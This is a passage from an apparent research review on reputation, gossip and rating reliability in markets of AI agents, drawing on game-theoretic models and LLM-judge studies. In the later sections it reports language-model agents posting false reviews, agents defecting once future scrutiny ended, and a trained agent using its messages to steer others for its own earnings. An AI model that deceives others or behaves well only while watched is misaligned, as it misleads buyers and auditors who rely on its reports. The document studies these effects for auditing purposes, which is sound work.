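The gap in the table also measures how much an agent gains in reputation by helping. Suppose the other agents help those they think are good and refuse the rest. An agent that helps a share p of the time then receives help with probability

(share of good ratings for a constant refuser) + p × gap.

If it acts once as donor and once as recipient in each round, it earns

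(b × gap − c) × p + b × (share of good ratings for a constant refuser).

With b = 10 and c = 2, an agent that helps with probability p earns 6.4p + 1.4 under simple standing. A constant helper therefore earns 7.8, while a constant refuser earns 1.4. Under private stern judging, the agent earns 5 − 2p. A constant helper then earns only 3, while a constant refuser earns 5, because helping costs 2 and doesn't improve the helper's reputation. If an auditor finds that raters speak equally well of agents that work and agents that don't, then reputation gives these agents no reason to work.

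Murase and Hilbe's main theorem is that no rule that sustains cooperation is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. It follows from this formula because earnings depend on how often an agent helps, not on whom it helps, and change linearly with p. As with image scoring under public assessment, the agent should therefore always help if b × gap is greater than c, and never help if it is smaller. Helping good agents and refusing bad ones is never the single best strategy. Under simple standing, an agent that does this helps 87.5% of the time and earns 7.0, while one that always helps earns 7.8.

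Murase and Hilbe explain the result with three people. Alice decides whether to help Bob, and Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her partly by his own opinion of Bob, so Alice would like to help Bob if Charlie thinks well of him. But she knows only her own opinion of Bob, and if opinions are independent, she can't use it to predict Charlie's. If they use simple standing and Alice thinks Bob is bad, there is still an 87.5% chance that Charlie thinks he is good. By helping, she raises the chance that Charlie calls her good from 14% to 98%, which gains her 8.4 in return for the 2 she gives up. She should therefore help Bob even though she thinks he is bad. If everyone reasons like Alice, nobody refuses to help defectors, so defecting becomes advantageous.

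In one special case, b × gap equals c and every strategy earns the same. An example is generous scoring, a version of image scoring in which raters forgive some refusals. Schmid's thesis shows that when everyone uses it, nobody can gain by switching. Murase and Hilbe point out that nobody loses by switching either, so other strategies can drift in. In the market of 100 agents, the gap would have to be c/b = 0.2. With 2% errors, raters would have to forgive about 79% of refusals, and h would be 0.975, so agents would help almost all the time. But a constant refuser would have 78% good ratings, compared with 98% for a constant helper, so a buyer who saw 39 good ratings out of 50 might hire an agent that had never done any work.

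The theorem leaves some ways for cooperation to survive. It covers populations with at most two strategies, and Murase and Hilbe note earlier work in which simple standing and constant helping coexisted when defectors competed with both. Group structure might also help. The theorem also applies only if opinions are fully independent, which is unlikely when many raters watch the same trade.

### If raters watch the same jobs

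Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by h<sub>G</sub>, the chance that one rater thinks Bob is good given that another does. If opinions are independent, h<sub>G</sub> equals h, the chance that a rater thinks Bob is good regardless of what others think. Under public assessment, h<sub>G</sub> is 1. Shared observation of trades, gossip, or a public institution that supplies information can raise h<sub>G</sub>. Alice can then infer something about Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, and refusing an agent she thinks is bad can become her best choice.

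If all raters watch every trade but each still makes mistakes 2% of the time, independently of the others, then under simple standing about 4% of opinions are that an agent is bad. Half of these are isolated mistakes about agents that nearly everyone else thinks are good. The other half concern the few agents that almost everyone thinks are bad, usually because such an agent mistakenly judged a good agent to be bad and refused to help it. So if Alice thinks Bob is bad, the chance that Charlie disagrees is about one half. Helping Bob is then worth about b/2 to her and costs c, so she should refuse only if b is less than about 2c. Murase and Hilbe derive this limit for rare errors, along with a lower limit of about b = c.

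In the market of 100 agents, b is 5c, so agents would still do better to help everyone. But while they follow the rule, a buyer could read their ratings more easily than before. Good ratings for an agent that always refuses would fall from 14% to about 6%, while one that always helps would still have 98%. This arrangement does not help under stern judging, where raters see the same action but start from different opinions of the recipient, so h<sub>G</sub> stays at one half and no ratio of b to c makes cooperation stable.

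Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reach a similar conclusion by a different method. In their model of a large population, everyone watches every action and makes separate errors in judging it. They test each of the 16 rules against the other 15. Stern judging is never stable. Simple standing is stable within a range of benefit-to-cost ratios, and the range widens as errors become rarer. If the ratio is above that range, agents that help everyone take over, and if it is below, agents that use image scoring do. When simple standing is stable and the error rate is e, agents help each other about 1 − 2e of the time, or 96% if e is 2%. Shunning can also be stable, but only in a narrow range and with hardly any cooperation.

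Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result seems to conflict with Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, in which simple standing almost disappeared. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to what each group studied. They tested whether a small group of newcomers with another rule would earn less than everyone else, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often each strategy would take over a population of 50, where chance also affects who copies whom. For an auditor, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result means that raters could keep using simple standing if the market already uses it, but it doesn't show that a new market would adopt it.

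### More forgiving raters, or finer scores

Private errors produce too many bad opinions, so making raters more lenient might help. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tests this with the leading eight. Under assessment generosity, a rater that would normally call an agent bad sometimes calls it good. The table shows the results for L1 in the same mixed population of 90 agents, with raters generous 5% of the time.

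| | L1 followers' bad opinions of each other | L1 followers' good opinions of constant refusers |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, no generosity | 0% | 0% |
| No errors, with generosity | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 5% errors, no generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 5% errors, with generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Generosity made the ratings worse in both respects under all eight rules, although it makes image scoring more stable. Each rater decides by itself when to be generous, so one may forgive a defector that the others still think is bad. If that rater then helps the defector, the others may mark the rater down, so generosity works like another source of error.

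Agents can instead be generous in their actions, sometimes helping an agent they still rate as bad. With a 5% error rate, this reduced the bad opinions that L1's followers held of each other from 11.6% to 10.9%, and the good opinions of refusers from 7.5% to 7.4%. In the simulations where strategies could change, a little of this generosity helped a few of the eight rules, but none reached full cooperation.

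Finer scores worked better in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), where each agent kept a numerical score for every other and helped those whose score met a threshold. Suppose agent 17 scores others from 0 to 5, moves a score by one point after each trade it sees, and treats 3 or more as good. If agent 23 has 5 points and agent 17 misreads one of its jobs, the score falls to 4. Agent 17 still helps agent 23, so the other raters have no reason to mark agent 17 down. Agent 17 would refuse only after misreading three jobs in a row, which has about a 1 in 8,000 chance at a 5% error rate.

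Schmid and colleagues found that scores of this kind correct errors, which lets four of the leading eight rules sustain cooperation even when information is private and unreliable. But scores can't make up for a rule that lets bad agents regain a good name too easily. Schmid's thesis concludes that a rule must avoid this to work under both public and private information.

The same buffer makes raters slower to notice a real change in conduct. If agent 23 stops doing careful work, a rater that gives it 5 points will still call it good after seeing two bad jobs. If that rater sees only one job in ten, agent 23 will do about 30 bad jobs on average before the rater changes its verdict. The buyer would notice sooner if the marketplace published the scores themselves, because she could see a fall from 5 to 3 while the label was still "good".

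## Does agreement among the agents show that a rating is right?

Agents that judge privately can settle their disagreements by talking. If 95 of 100 raters then think well of agent 17, some of the 95 may never have seen it work and may have adopted another rater's opinion. A buyer who finds this agreement therefore can't assume that she has 95 witnesses.

### How copying produces agreement

In the model from Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, every agent first plays the donation game with every other. Each rater then privately judges each donor on one of that donor's games, picked at random, and occasionally reaches the wrong verdict. The raters then gossip for a set number of rounds. In each round, for each agent being discussed, every rater picks a peer at random and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent. After the last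 round, the agents play and judge again.

Suppose agents 23 and 60 disagree about agent 17. In a market of 100, there is a 1% chance that both copy the same peer in the next round and so agree. Otherwise they copy two randomly chosen opinions, which differ as often as before. Each round therefore removes about 1% of the disagreement in the market, and after T rounds a share e<sup>−T/100</sup> is left. That is 89% after 12 rounds, 67% after 40 and 37% after 100. Kawakatsu and colleagues write τ for the number of rounds divided by the number of agents, so the share left is e<sup>−τ</sup>.

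They also model gossip with a single source. Each rater has a probability Q of consulting the same agent and adopting its opinion. Two raters both adopt it with probability Q², which reduces disagreement to 1 − Q² of its original level. If Q is about 0.8, this has the same effect as 100 rounds of copying. If raters look at a marketplace's published score before they rate, that score could act as such a source.

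Raters who copy each other's opinions add no new observations. Suppose agent 17 has skimped, and 90 raters think it is bad while 10 wrongly think it is good. A buyer who asks all of them before they gossip will get the right answer from the majority. During gossip, raters copy each opinion in proportion to how many of them hold it, so the expected share who think the agent is good stays at 10%. If they continue until everyone agrees, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will think it is good and give the buyer the wrong answer.

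### How much gossip cooperation needs

Kawakatsu and colleagues derive how much gossip it takes to sustain cooperation under stern judging, which fails when opinions are independent. Let x be b/c and e the chance of a wrong verdict, and suppose donors always do what they intend. Cooperation is stable if x is greater than 1/(1 − 2e) and τ is greater than

τ* = ln{[2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − e)))] × x/(x − 1/(1 − 2e))}.

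With b = 10, c = 2 and 2% errors, x is 5 and the two factors are 0.886 and 1.263, so τ* is 0.113. In the market of 100 agents, 12 rounds of copying between observations would be enough, or 32 if careful work took 5 units from the donor instead of 2. Kawakatsu and colleagues tested stability against agents that always help or always refuse. Murase and Hilbe show that the same threshold holds against any other plan for when to help.

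Gossip also raises Murase and Hilbe's h<sub>G</sub>, the chance that one rater thinks well of an agent given that another does. In this model,

1 − h<sub>G</sub> = (1 − h)e<sup>−τ</sup>,

where h is again the share of good opinions. Since raters using stern judging approve of donors that agree with them about the recipient, 2% errors give

h = 0.98 − 0.96 × 2h(1 − h)e<sup>−τ</sup>.

The table shows the solutions for a market of 100 agents that all follow stern judging, and how often those agents would think well of a newcomer that always helps or always refuses.

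| Rounds of copying | h | h<sub>G</sub> | Good opinions of a constant helper | Good opinions of a constant refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (private) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 56% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 92% | 8% |
| Unlimited (public) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 96% | 4% |

Gossip makes these ratings far more informative, even though copying adds no observations. It improves the next set of judgements, because raters that share a view of the recipient judge the donor's refusal in the same way, so agents get credit for justified refusals. But all the raters now make the remaining errors together. The 4% in the last row means that about one time in 25, every rater thinks well of an agent that never helps.

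### When gossip distorts what it passes on

Small distortions can add up over many rounds. Suppose a bad opinion turns good 1% of the time when a rater copies it, while good opinions never turn bad. An agent that starts with 10 good opinions out of 100 will have about 67 good ones after 100 rounds of copying.

Kawakatsu and colleagues found that under stern judging, a bias towards praise reduces the gossip needed for stable cooperation, because agents think better of each other. A bias towards blame usually has the opposite effect, but when gossip is noisy, a strong one can also help because it brings agents to agreement faster. Noise in both directions makes cooperation harder to sustain, and no amount of gossip can fully make up for it. False reports can therefore help cooperation in this model if they bring opinions together.

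Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, reached a different conclusion about false praise. In their simulations, agents worked in groups and chose some of their partners by reputation. Reporting a defector as a cooperator did more harm than the reverse error, because it let defectors into groups. In groups of four, cooperators survived even when listeners mistook almost half of good reports for bad ones. A human buyer also uses ratings to avoid bad workers, so she is more like these agents than those in the first model. A bias towards praise could lead her to hire the wrong agent even if it helped the agents in the first model cooperate.

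### What happens when agents learn from gossip

The agents in both models choose from a few fixed strategies. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) instead trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. Each agent had an opinion of every other on a scale from −1 to 1. At each step, it replaced that opinion with the average opinion held by agents within a set distance, called the broadcast radius. A radius of zero kept opinions private, and an infinite radius shared them with everyone. An agent's reward included its reputation, calculated from the whole population's opinions of it, so it had a reason to behave well even at a radius of zero.

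In one experiment, 15 agents played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly formed groups of five. They learned to defect without reputation, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it, and the radius made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest that agents met so many others directly that gossip added little.

The radius mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples, which stop regrowing in an area once agents have picked them all. Agents can temporarily remove each other from play. Without reputation, the average harvest per agent peaked at about 67 apples, then fell to about 50 as agents stripped the field. With reputation, it rose above 110 at every radius and was highest when everyone shared opinions. But full sharing made harvests less equal. Wu and Silva think this may be because every agent could recognise one with a bad reputation and repeatedly exclude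 it.

They warn that gossip can lead agents to agree on an inaccurate assessment, but they did not measure how often this happened. Their "punishment accuracy" is the share of exclusions aimed at agents with a negative reputation, whether or not those agents deserved that reputation.

The rules of Harvest show how an undeserved reputation could spread. An agent that sees no apples nearby marks down every agent in view, regardless of who picked the apples. Suppose agent A has just walked into an area that others stripped. One of the other nine agents sees it there and marks it down, while the other eight have a neutral opinion of it. With full sharing, all nine adopt the average, which is slightly negative. Each agent sees another in one of two colours, depending on whether its opinion of that agent is negative, so all nine now agree that A is bad because of one agent's undeserved rating.

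### Measuring agreement in the image matrix

An auditor who can see individual ratings can calculate h<sub>G</sub> herself. For each agent, she finds g, the share of raters that think well of it. In a large market, h is the average of g, and h<sub>G</sub> is the average of g² divided by the average of g.

Two markets can both have 75% good opinions but different values of h<sub>G</sub>. In the first, 75 of 100 raters think well of each agent, so h<sub>G</sub> is 0.75, the same as h, as it would be if opinions were independent. In the second, everyone thinks well of the same 75 agents and badly of the other 25, so h<sub>G</sub> is 1.

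The second result doesn't show that raters copied each other, because accurate raters that never communicate would produce the same matrix if 75 agents did careful work and 25 never did. The assessment rule can also create agreement. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, simulated 171 strategies in populations where everyone judged privately and nobody gossiped. If opinions are independent, two raters agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², which is 62.5% when h is 0.75. Under some rules, agreement was well above this baseline. Under image scoring, for example, raters that see the same act of help all approve of it, whatever they think of the recipient.

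### How many independent reports are there?

What matters to the auditor is whether raters make the same mistakes. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two raters. It is 0 if one rater's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of independent reports from n raters is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) takes this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. The average of n independent reports has 1/n the variance of a single report. Correlated errors cancel out less, so they make the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent reports whose average would have this larger variance.

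If the correlation r is 0.5, then 100 raters count as 100/50.5, or about two, independent raters. A thousand raters would still count as about two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 100 raters count as only about 17.

In the gossip model, the correlation between two raters' opinions of the same agent is 1 − e<sup>−τ</sup>, where τ measures the amount of gossip. Under stern judging, cooperation stabilises with 12 rounds of copying, which make 100 raters equivalent to about eight independent ones. After 40 rounds they are equivalent to about three, and after 100 rounds to about 1.6. So the copying that the agents need to sustain cooperation also removes most of the independent opinions an auditor could use to check a rating.

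### Raters that agree without talking

Raters can also make the same mistakes because they run on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

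Kohli tested models as judges, which is closer to what a rater does. Nine models from seven model families decided, among other tasks, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

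Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40), so using different companies' models did not help much.

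*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check labels for online products, reports a larger difference, with 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that asking the same model again adds the least. The table compares the effective numbers.

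| Judges | Reports | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model asked ten times (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
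| Five smaller open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading and five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The mixed panel in the last row provided the most independent evidence because leading and smaller models shared few errors. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, so more independent evidence does not guarantee a better verdict. Hossain and colleagues also found that if the errors are concentrated in one group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority verdicts become less reliable.

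None of these experiments measured ratings of trades between agents, where r may be different. The auditor also may not know which models the raters run on. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a test that needs only the models' outputs. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs of models whose responses shared more structure also tended to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. The relationship was modest, so an auditor could use the test to find raters that may make the same mistakes, but not to calculate r.

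### Records that would separate the causes

To detect copying, the auditor needs verdicts that raters submitted before they could see anyone else's. Suppose 60 of 100 such verdicts on agent 17 are bad. A week later, the agent has done no new jobs, but 95 of its published ratings are good. Gossip must have changed the raters' opinions, so the earlier verdicts are better evidence. If the marketplace stores only each rater's latest rating, the auditor sees the 95 good ratings but not the earlier verdicts that would make her doubt them.

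The auditor also needs to know which job each rater saw. If 40 complaints trace back to three jobs, she has evidence about only three jobs, however many raters watched them. Hossain and colleagues show that counting every vote separately can mislead an evaluator. They compared sets of good and bad answers, with ten judges voting on each pair. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted as an independent observation, but not when each pair of answers counted once. An auditor comparing agents 17 and 23 should likewise count jobs rather than ratings.

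Timestamps can help an auditor tell whether a rating is independent. If a rater changes its opinion of an agent without having seen a new job, the change probably came from another rater. Timestamps help less when a rater watches a job and also reads the existing ratings before giving its own. Its rating then looks the same as an independent one, unless the marketplace also records when the rater opened the ratings page.

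Raters can make the same mistake without any contact because of the models they run on, and early verdicts don't reveal these shared errors. To measure them, the auditor needs some jobs whose quality she already knows. Suppose agent 17 delivers a translation with a known mistake, and 90 of 100 raters approve it before discussing it. They can't have copied one another, so all 90 missed the mistake, unless they had agreed on their verdicts in advance, in which case some may have approved it knowingly.

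## How truthful is gossip among people and among AI agents?

A rater that approves a bad translation may have missed the mistake, or it may have seen it and lied. The gossip models described so far leave out deliberate lies, because their raters pass on whatever opinion they hold. Whether a real rater reports honestly depends partly on what it gains by being believed.

### When a lie pays

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, model a speaker who tells a listener about a third party, the target. The listener then deals with the target, and the speaker gains or loses according to its stake in each of them. A stake of 0.5 means that the speaker gains half a unit for every unit the other gains, and a negative stake means that it gains when the other loses. If the speaker's stakes are v<sub>L</sub> in the listener and v<sub>T</sub> in the target,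 and these two end up with E<sub>L</sub> and E<sub>T</sub>, the speaker gets

v<sub>L</sub>E<sub>L</sub> + v<sub>T</sub>E<sub>T</sub>.

The speaker does best by giving whichever report, true or false, makes this sum larger. Wu and colleagues assume that the speaker knows whether the target cooperates or defects and that the listener believes the report.

To apply the formula to the human buyer, suppose she would pay agent 17 a price of 6 for a translation worth 10 to her, and careful work takes 2 units of computing. If a rater's praise leads her to hire a careful agent, she and the agent each gain 4. If it leads her to hire an agent that delivers a useless translation, she loses 6 and the agent gains 6. If the rater discourages her from hiring, neither gains anything. The table shows what the rater gains by praising each kind of agent.

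| Rater | Stake in buyer | Stake in agent 17 | Gain from praising a careful agent | Gain from praising a careless agent | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for the buyer | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −3 | tell the truth |
| Works for the buyer, trades with agent 17 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | −1.5 | tell the truth |
| Partner of agent 17 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | always praise |
| Rival of agent 17 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −3 | always blame |
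| No stake in either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |

With these numbers, a rater benefits from telling the truth about both kinds of agent only if its stake in the buyer is larger than the absolute value of its stake in agent 17. Most raters inside the market have no stake in an outside buyer, so even a weak tie to agent 17 is enough to determine what they say.

Gossip between the agents can be unrelated to what the target did. In the donation game, one of four games that Wu and colleagues analyse, the listener decides whether to help the target. Help gives the target b and takes c from the listener, and the speaker's stakes in the target and listener are v<sub>T</sub> and v<sub>L</sub>. The speaker gains from honesty about a cooperating target if v<sub>T</sub>b > v<sub>L</sub>c, and from honesty about a defecting target if v<sub>L</sub>c > v<sub>T</sub>b. These conditions are opposites,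 so apart from a tie, the speaker's best report is the same whatever the target has done. With b = 10 and c = 2, a speaker with equal positive stakes in everyone would praise every agent it discussed, because help gives the target more than it takes from the listener.

The model covers a single meeting, so the speaker cannot lose its own reputation by lying, and the target cannot retaliate. Wu and colleagues found few studies to compare with the model, but the results of those few fit it. For example, people were more likely to describe a cooperative person as a free rider if that person was a rival. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022) makes a similar point about motives in its title.

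An agent can also lie about itself. In a model by Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), if everyone relies on single reports, defectors can claim to be helpful, receive help and give none, and they spread until cooperation breaks down. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) summarise this model in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* and suggest that several reports about the same person would protect listeners. They tested this idea on students.

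### How much of the record survives in a comment

An earlier experiment established that people can use gossip in place of observation. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues had 14 groups of nine students play a game in which they could write short comments about each other's conduct. The comments reflected how cooperative the person had been, and readers acted on them, though only marginally when the comments described extremes. Giardini and Vilone note that gossip can sway people strongly even when they can observe the actions themselves.

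The 2008 experiment compared how donors responded to a single comment, three comments and the full record. The 132 participants were biology students in Kiel and Vienna, in groups of 12. A donor could give up €1.25 so that another student received €2. After six rounds, each student saw all six decisions by each of three others and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about each person. Later, each student met the same recipient three times without knowing it. They saw the recipient's six decisions one time, a single comment another time, and three comments by different writers the other time. The table gives the share of donors who helped, calculated from the lines that Sommerfeld and colleagues fitted to their results.

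| Times the recipient had helped, out of six | Donor saw the full record | Donor saw one comment | Donor saw three comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 6 | 80% | 75% | 84% |

Donors distinguished helpful from unhelpful recipients more sharply when they saw three comments than when they saw the full record. Perhaps the comment writers had already judged whether a recipient with a mixed record was helpful, which made the donor's choice easier. The full record also has the least certain of the three fitted lines, and its trend could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

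Writers and readers often understood the same comment differently. Both rated how positive it was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the writer's rating explained only 20% of the variation in the reader's. For the average of three comments, it explained 39%. A buyer who reads one honest remark about agent 17 may therefore misjudge how favourable the writer meant it to be.

In other rounds, Sommerfeld and colleagues showed donors preselected comments that the donors believed other participants had written. Donors helped more when two of three comments were positive than when two were negative. A lone liar would therefore have had little influence, but donors would have followed a lying majority. If three writers each lie independently one time in five, the chance that at least two lie is about 10%. That chance rises to 65% if each lies three times in five.

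The writers in this experiment had little reason to lie, because they never played with the people they wrote about. Fonseca and Peters studied less reliable gossip in *Will any gossip do?* (2018) and concluded that gossip need not be perfectly accurate to promote trust, although Wu and colleagues cite the paper among studies showing that gossip fails once enough of it is false. In *Truth, lies, and gossip* (2020), Peters and Fonseca gave speakers a reason to mislead. Speakers were more honest with their own group. They lied more often to members of another group, who were in the position of an outside buyer, when the truth would have helped those listeners.

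### Rivals and second opinions

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, gave speakers a reason to lie about the target instead. In their experiment, 234 students in Budapest played the Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners. Each player earned 1,500 forints if both cooperated and 500 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2,000 and the other player nothing. From the sixth round on, participants could send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and each privately scored the others from 0 to 100. Each participant also had five rivals, and gained 20 forints under high competition, or 2 under low competition, for every point by which their average score exceeded the rivals' average. They lost the same amount for every point below it.

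Participants spoke worse of their rivals. The odds of a more positive message were about a quarter lower if the target was a rival. But the target's conduct had a larger effect. The odds almost quadrupled if the target had just cooperated with the sender, and fell by about three quarters if the target had defected. Raising the stakes from 2 forints to 20 did not significantly increase the bias against rivals.

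Participants gave hearsay almost as much weight as their own experience. A happy face from a sender raised the target's score by about 7 points compared with a neutral one, and a sad face lowered it by about 5. When a partner cooperated or defected with them directly, participants changed that partner's score by about 9 points. They largely ignored bad news from senders they distrusted.

In some sessions, a participant who had received one message could ask for a second opinion on the same person. This removed the bias against rivals under low competition, but not under high competition. Participants also became more cautious with praise, and second opinions often contradicted the first. Scores averaged 37.5 in these sessions, compared with 47.9 in sessions without second opinions or return messages, and cooperation averaged 31% instead of 42%. A market that encourages buyers to ask around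 may reduce lying but also make them more suspicious of good agents.

Even with biased gossip, people who had cooperated more received more cooperation. But the overall cooperation rate, which rose from 39% to 52% when gossip began, had fallen to 30% by the last round. An auditor who finds that reputations match conduct therefore can't conclude that most agents behave well.

### Language models that gossip in public

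Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, ran a similar game with AI agents. In their system, ALIGN, a recipient sees what the donor did, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message to everyone. Agents can read all earlier messages before they act. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own long-term earnings, and warn donors that the recipient will publish a permanent message about them.

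In the main donation game, b was 5, c was 1, and all nine agents ran on the same language model. Every pair met once, for a total of 36 games, and each agent was the donor in four. Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, and repeated the experiment five times for each of eight models released in 2024 and 2025. They also replaced the written messages with a 0 or a 1, with or without telling the agents that 1 meant approval. The table shows how often donors helped.

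| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
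| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the others as chat models. The reasoning models never helped without gossip, and with it they helped in 69% to 100% of games. They also helped less when future rounds counted for less. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. In theory, an agent can gain from helping only if γ is at least c/b, here 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always helped at γ = 0.99, helped 80% of the time at 0.5, and never helped at 0.1. When the agents knew which round would be the last, all four reasoning models refused to help almost every time, even with gossip. Praise for such an agent therefore describes how it acts when it expects future partners to read about its behavior.

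Zhu and colleagues conclude that 0s and 1s cannot fully replace written gossip. The evidence is clear when the signals have no agreed meaning, since o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. With an agreed meaning, four models still cooperated less than with written messages, but their results varied greatly between runs, and none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error. Telling the agents what 0 and 1 mean may therefore achieve most of what the written messages did, and it would help a buyer too.

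A market in the same study is closer to the buyer's situation. Six buyers dealt with six sellers, who could save money by supplying low-quality products, and buyers could publish reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the share of high-quality products rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. With o4-mini, the share barely changed, from 82% to 83%. The buyers had little reason to lie in their reviews, since they never competed with the sellers.

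### Were the messages true?

Some messages in ALIGN were false. After receiving nothing, a Gemini agent thanked the donor and said he had cooperated. A Qwen agent that had received help accused the donor of defecting and advised others to refuse him. Zhu and colleagues classified messages by tone but did not count false statements. In a version where both partners chose at once, 43% of the reasoning models' messages about a defection were negative in tone, as were 38% of the chat models' messages. These figures don't measure how often the agents lied, because a neutral message can still report a defection accurately. But a buyer who looked only for negative messages would miss more than half of the defections.

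In theory, ALIGN gives witnesses no incentive to tell the truth. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, by describing a strategy for all agents to follow. A donor helps any recipient that nobody has ever reported for refusing, and refuses the rest. Recipients report truthfully what donors did. If agents alternate between the two roles, an agent that keeps helping can expect

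−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 198, while a donor that refuses gets nothing from then on. The recipient's future payoff doesn't depend on what it writes, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. This places it in the last row of the table of raters above, and even a small stake in how the donor fares would make it always praise or always blame the donor.

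The strategy also shares image scoring's flaw. It requires an agent to refuse a reported defector, but the agent loses its own clean record when the defector truthfully reports the refusal. Having recipients report only unjustified refusals can repair the equilibrium, but then an agent that punishes a defector depends on the defector not to report a refusal it deserved. Other agents could check the log and see that the complaint came from a defector, and a buyer should do the same before she counts a complaint against agent 17.

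Lin and colleagues trained an agent to choose both its actions and what it said about others. They rewarded it only for its own earnings, so it learned to use its messages to steer how the rest of the population behaved. In a population that followed fixed rules, it earned 99% of what full cooperation would have earned. An agent trained this way reports accurately only where accuracy raises its earnings, and its reports could change if the other agents do.

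### Cooperation without any reports

Zhu and colleagues also claim that without gossip, universal refusal is the only equilibrium, even if the game never ends. They argue that a donor's future cannot depend on what it does, because only the recipient sees a refusal and the two agents never meet again. They overlook how the recipient may then treat other agents.

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that cooperation can survive in a finite group of strangers who see only their own games. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. The people they defect against do the same, and eventually the defection reaches the person who started it.

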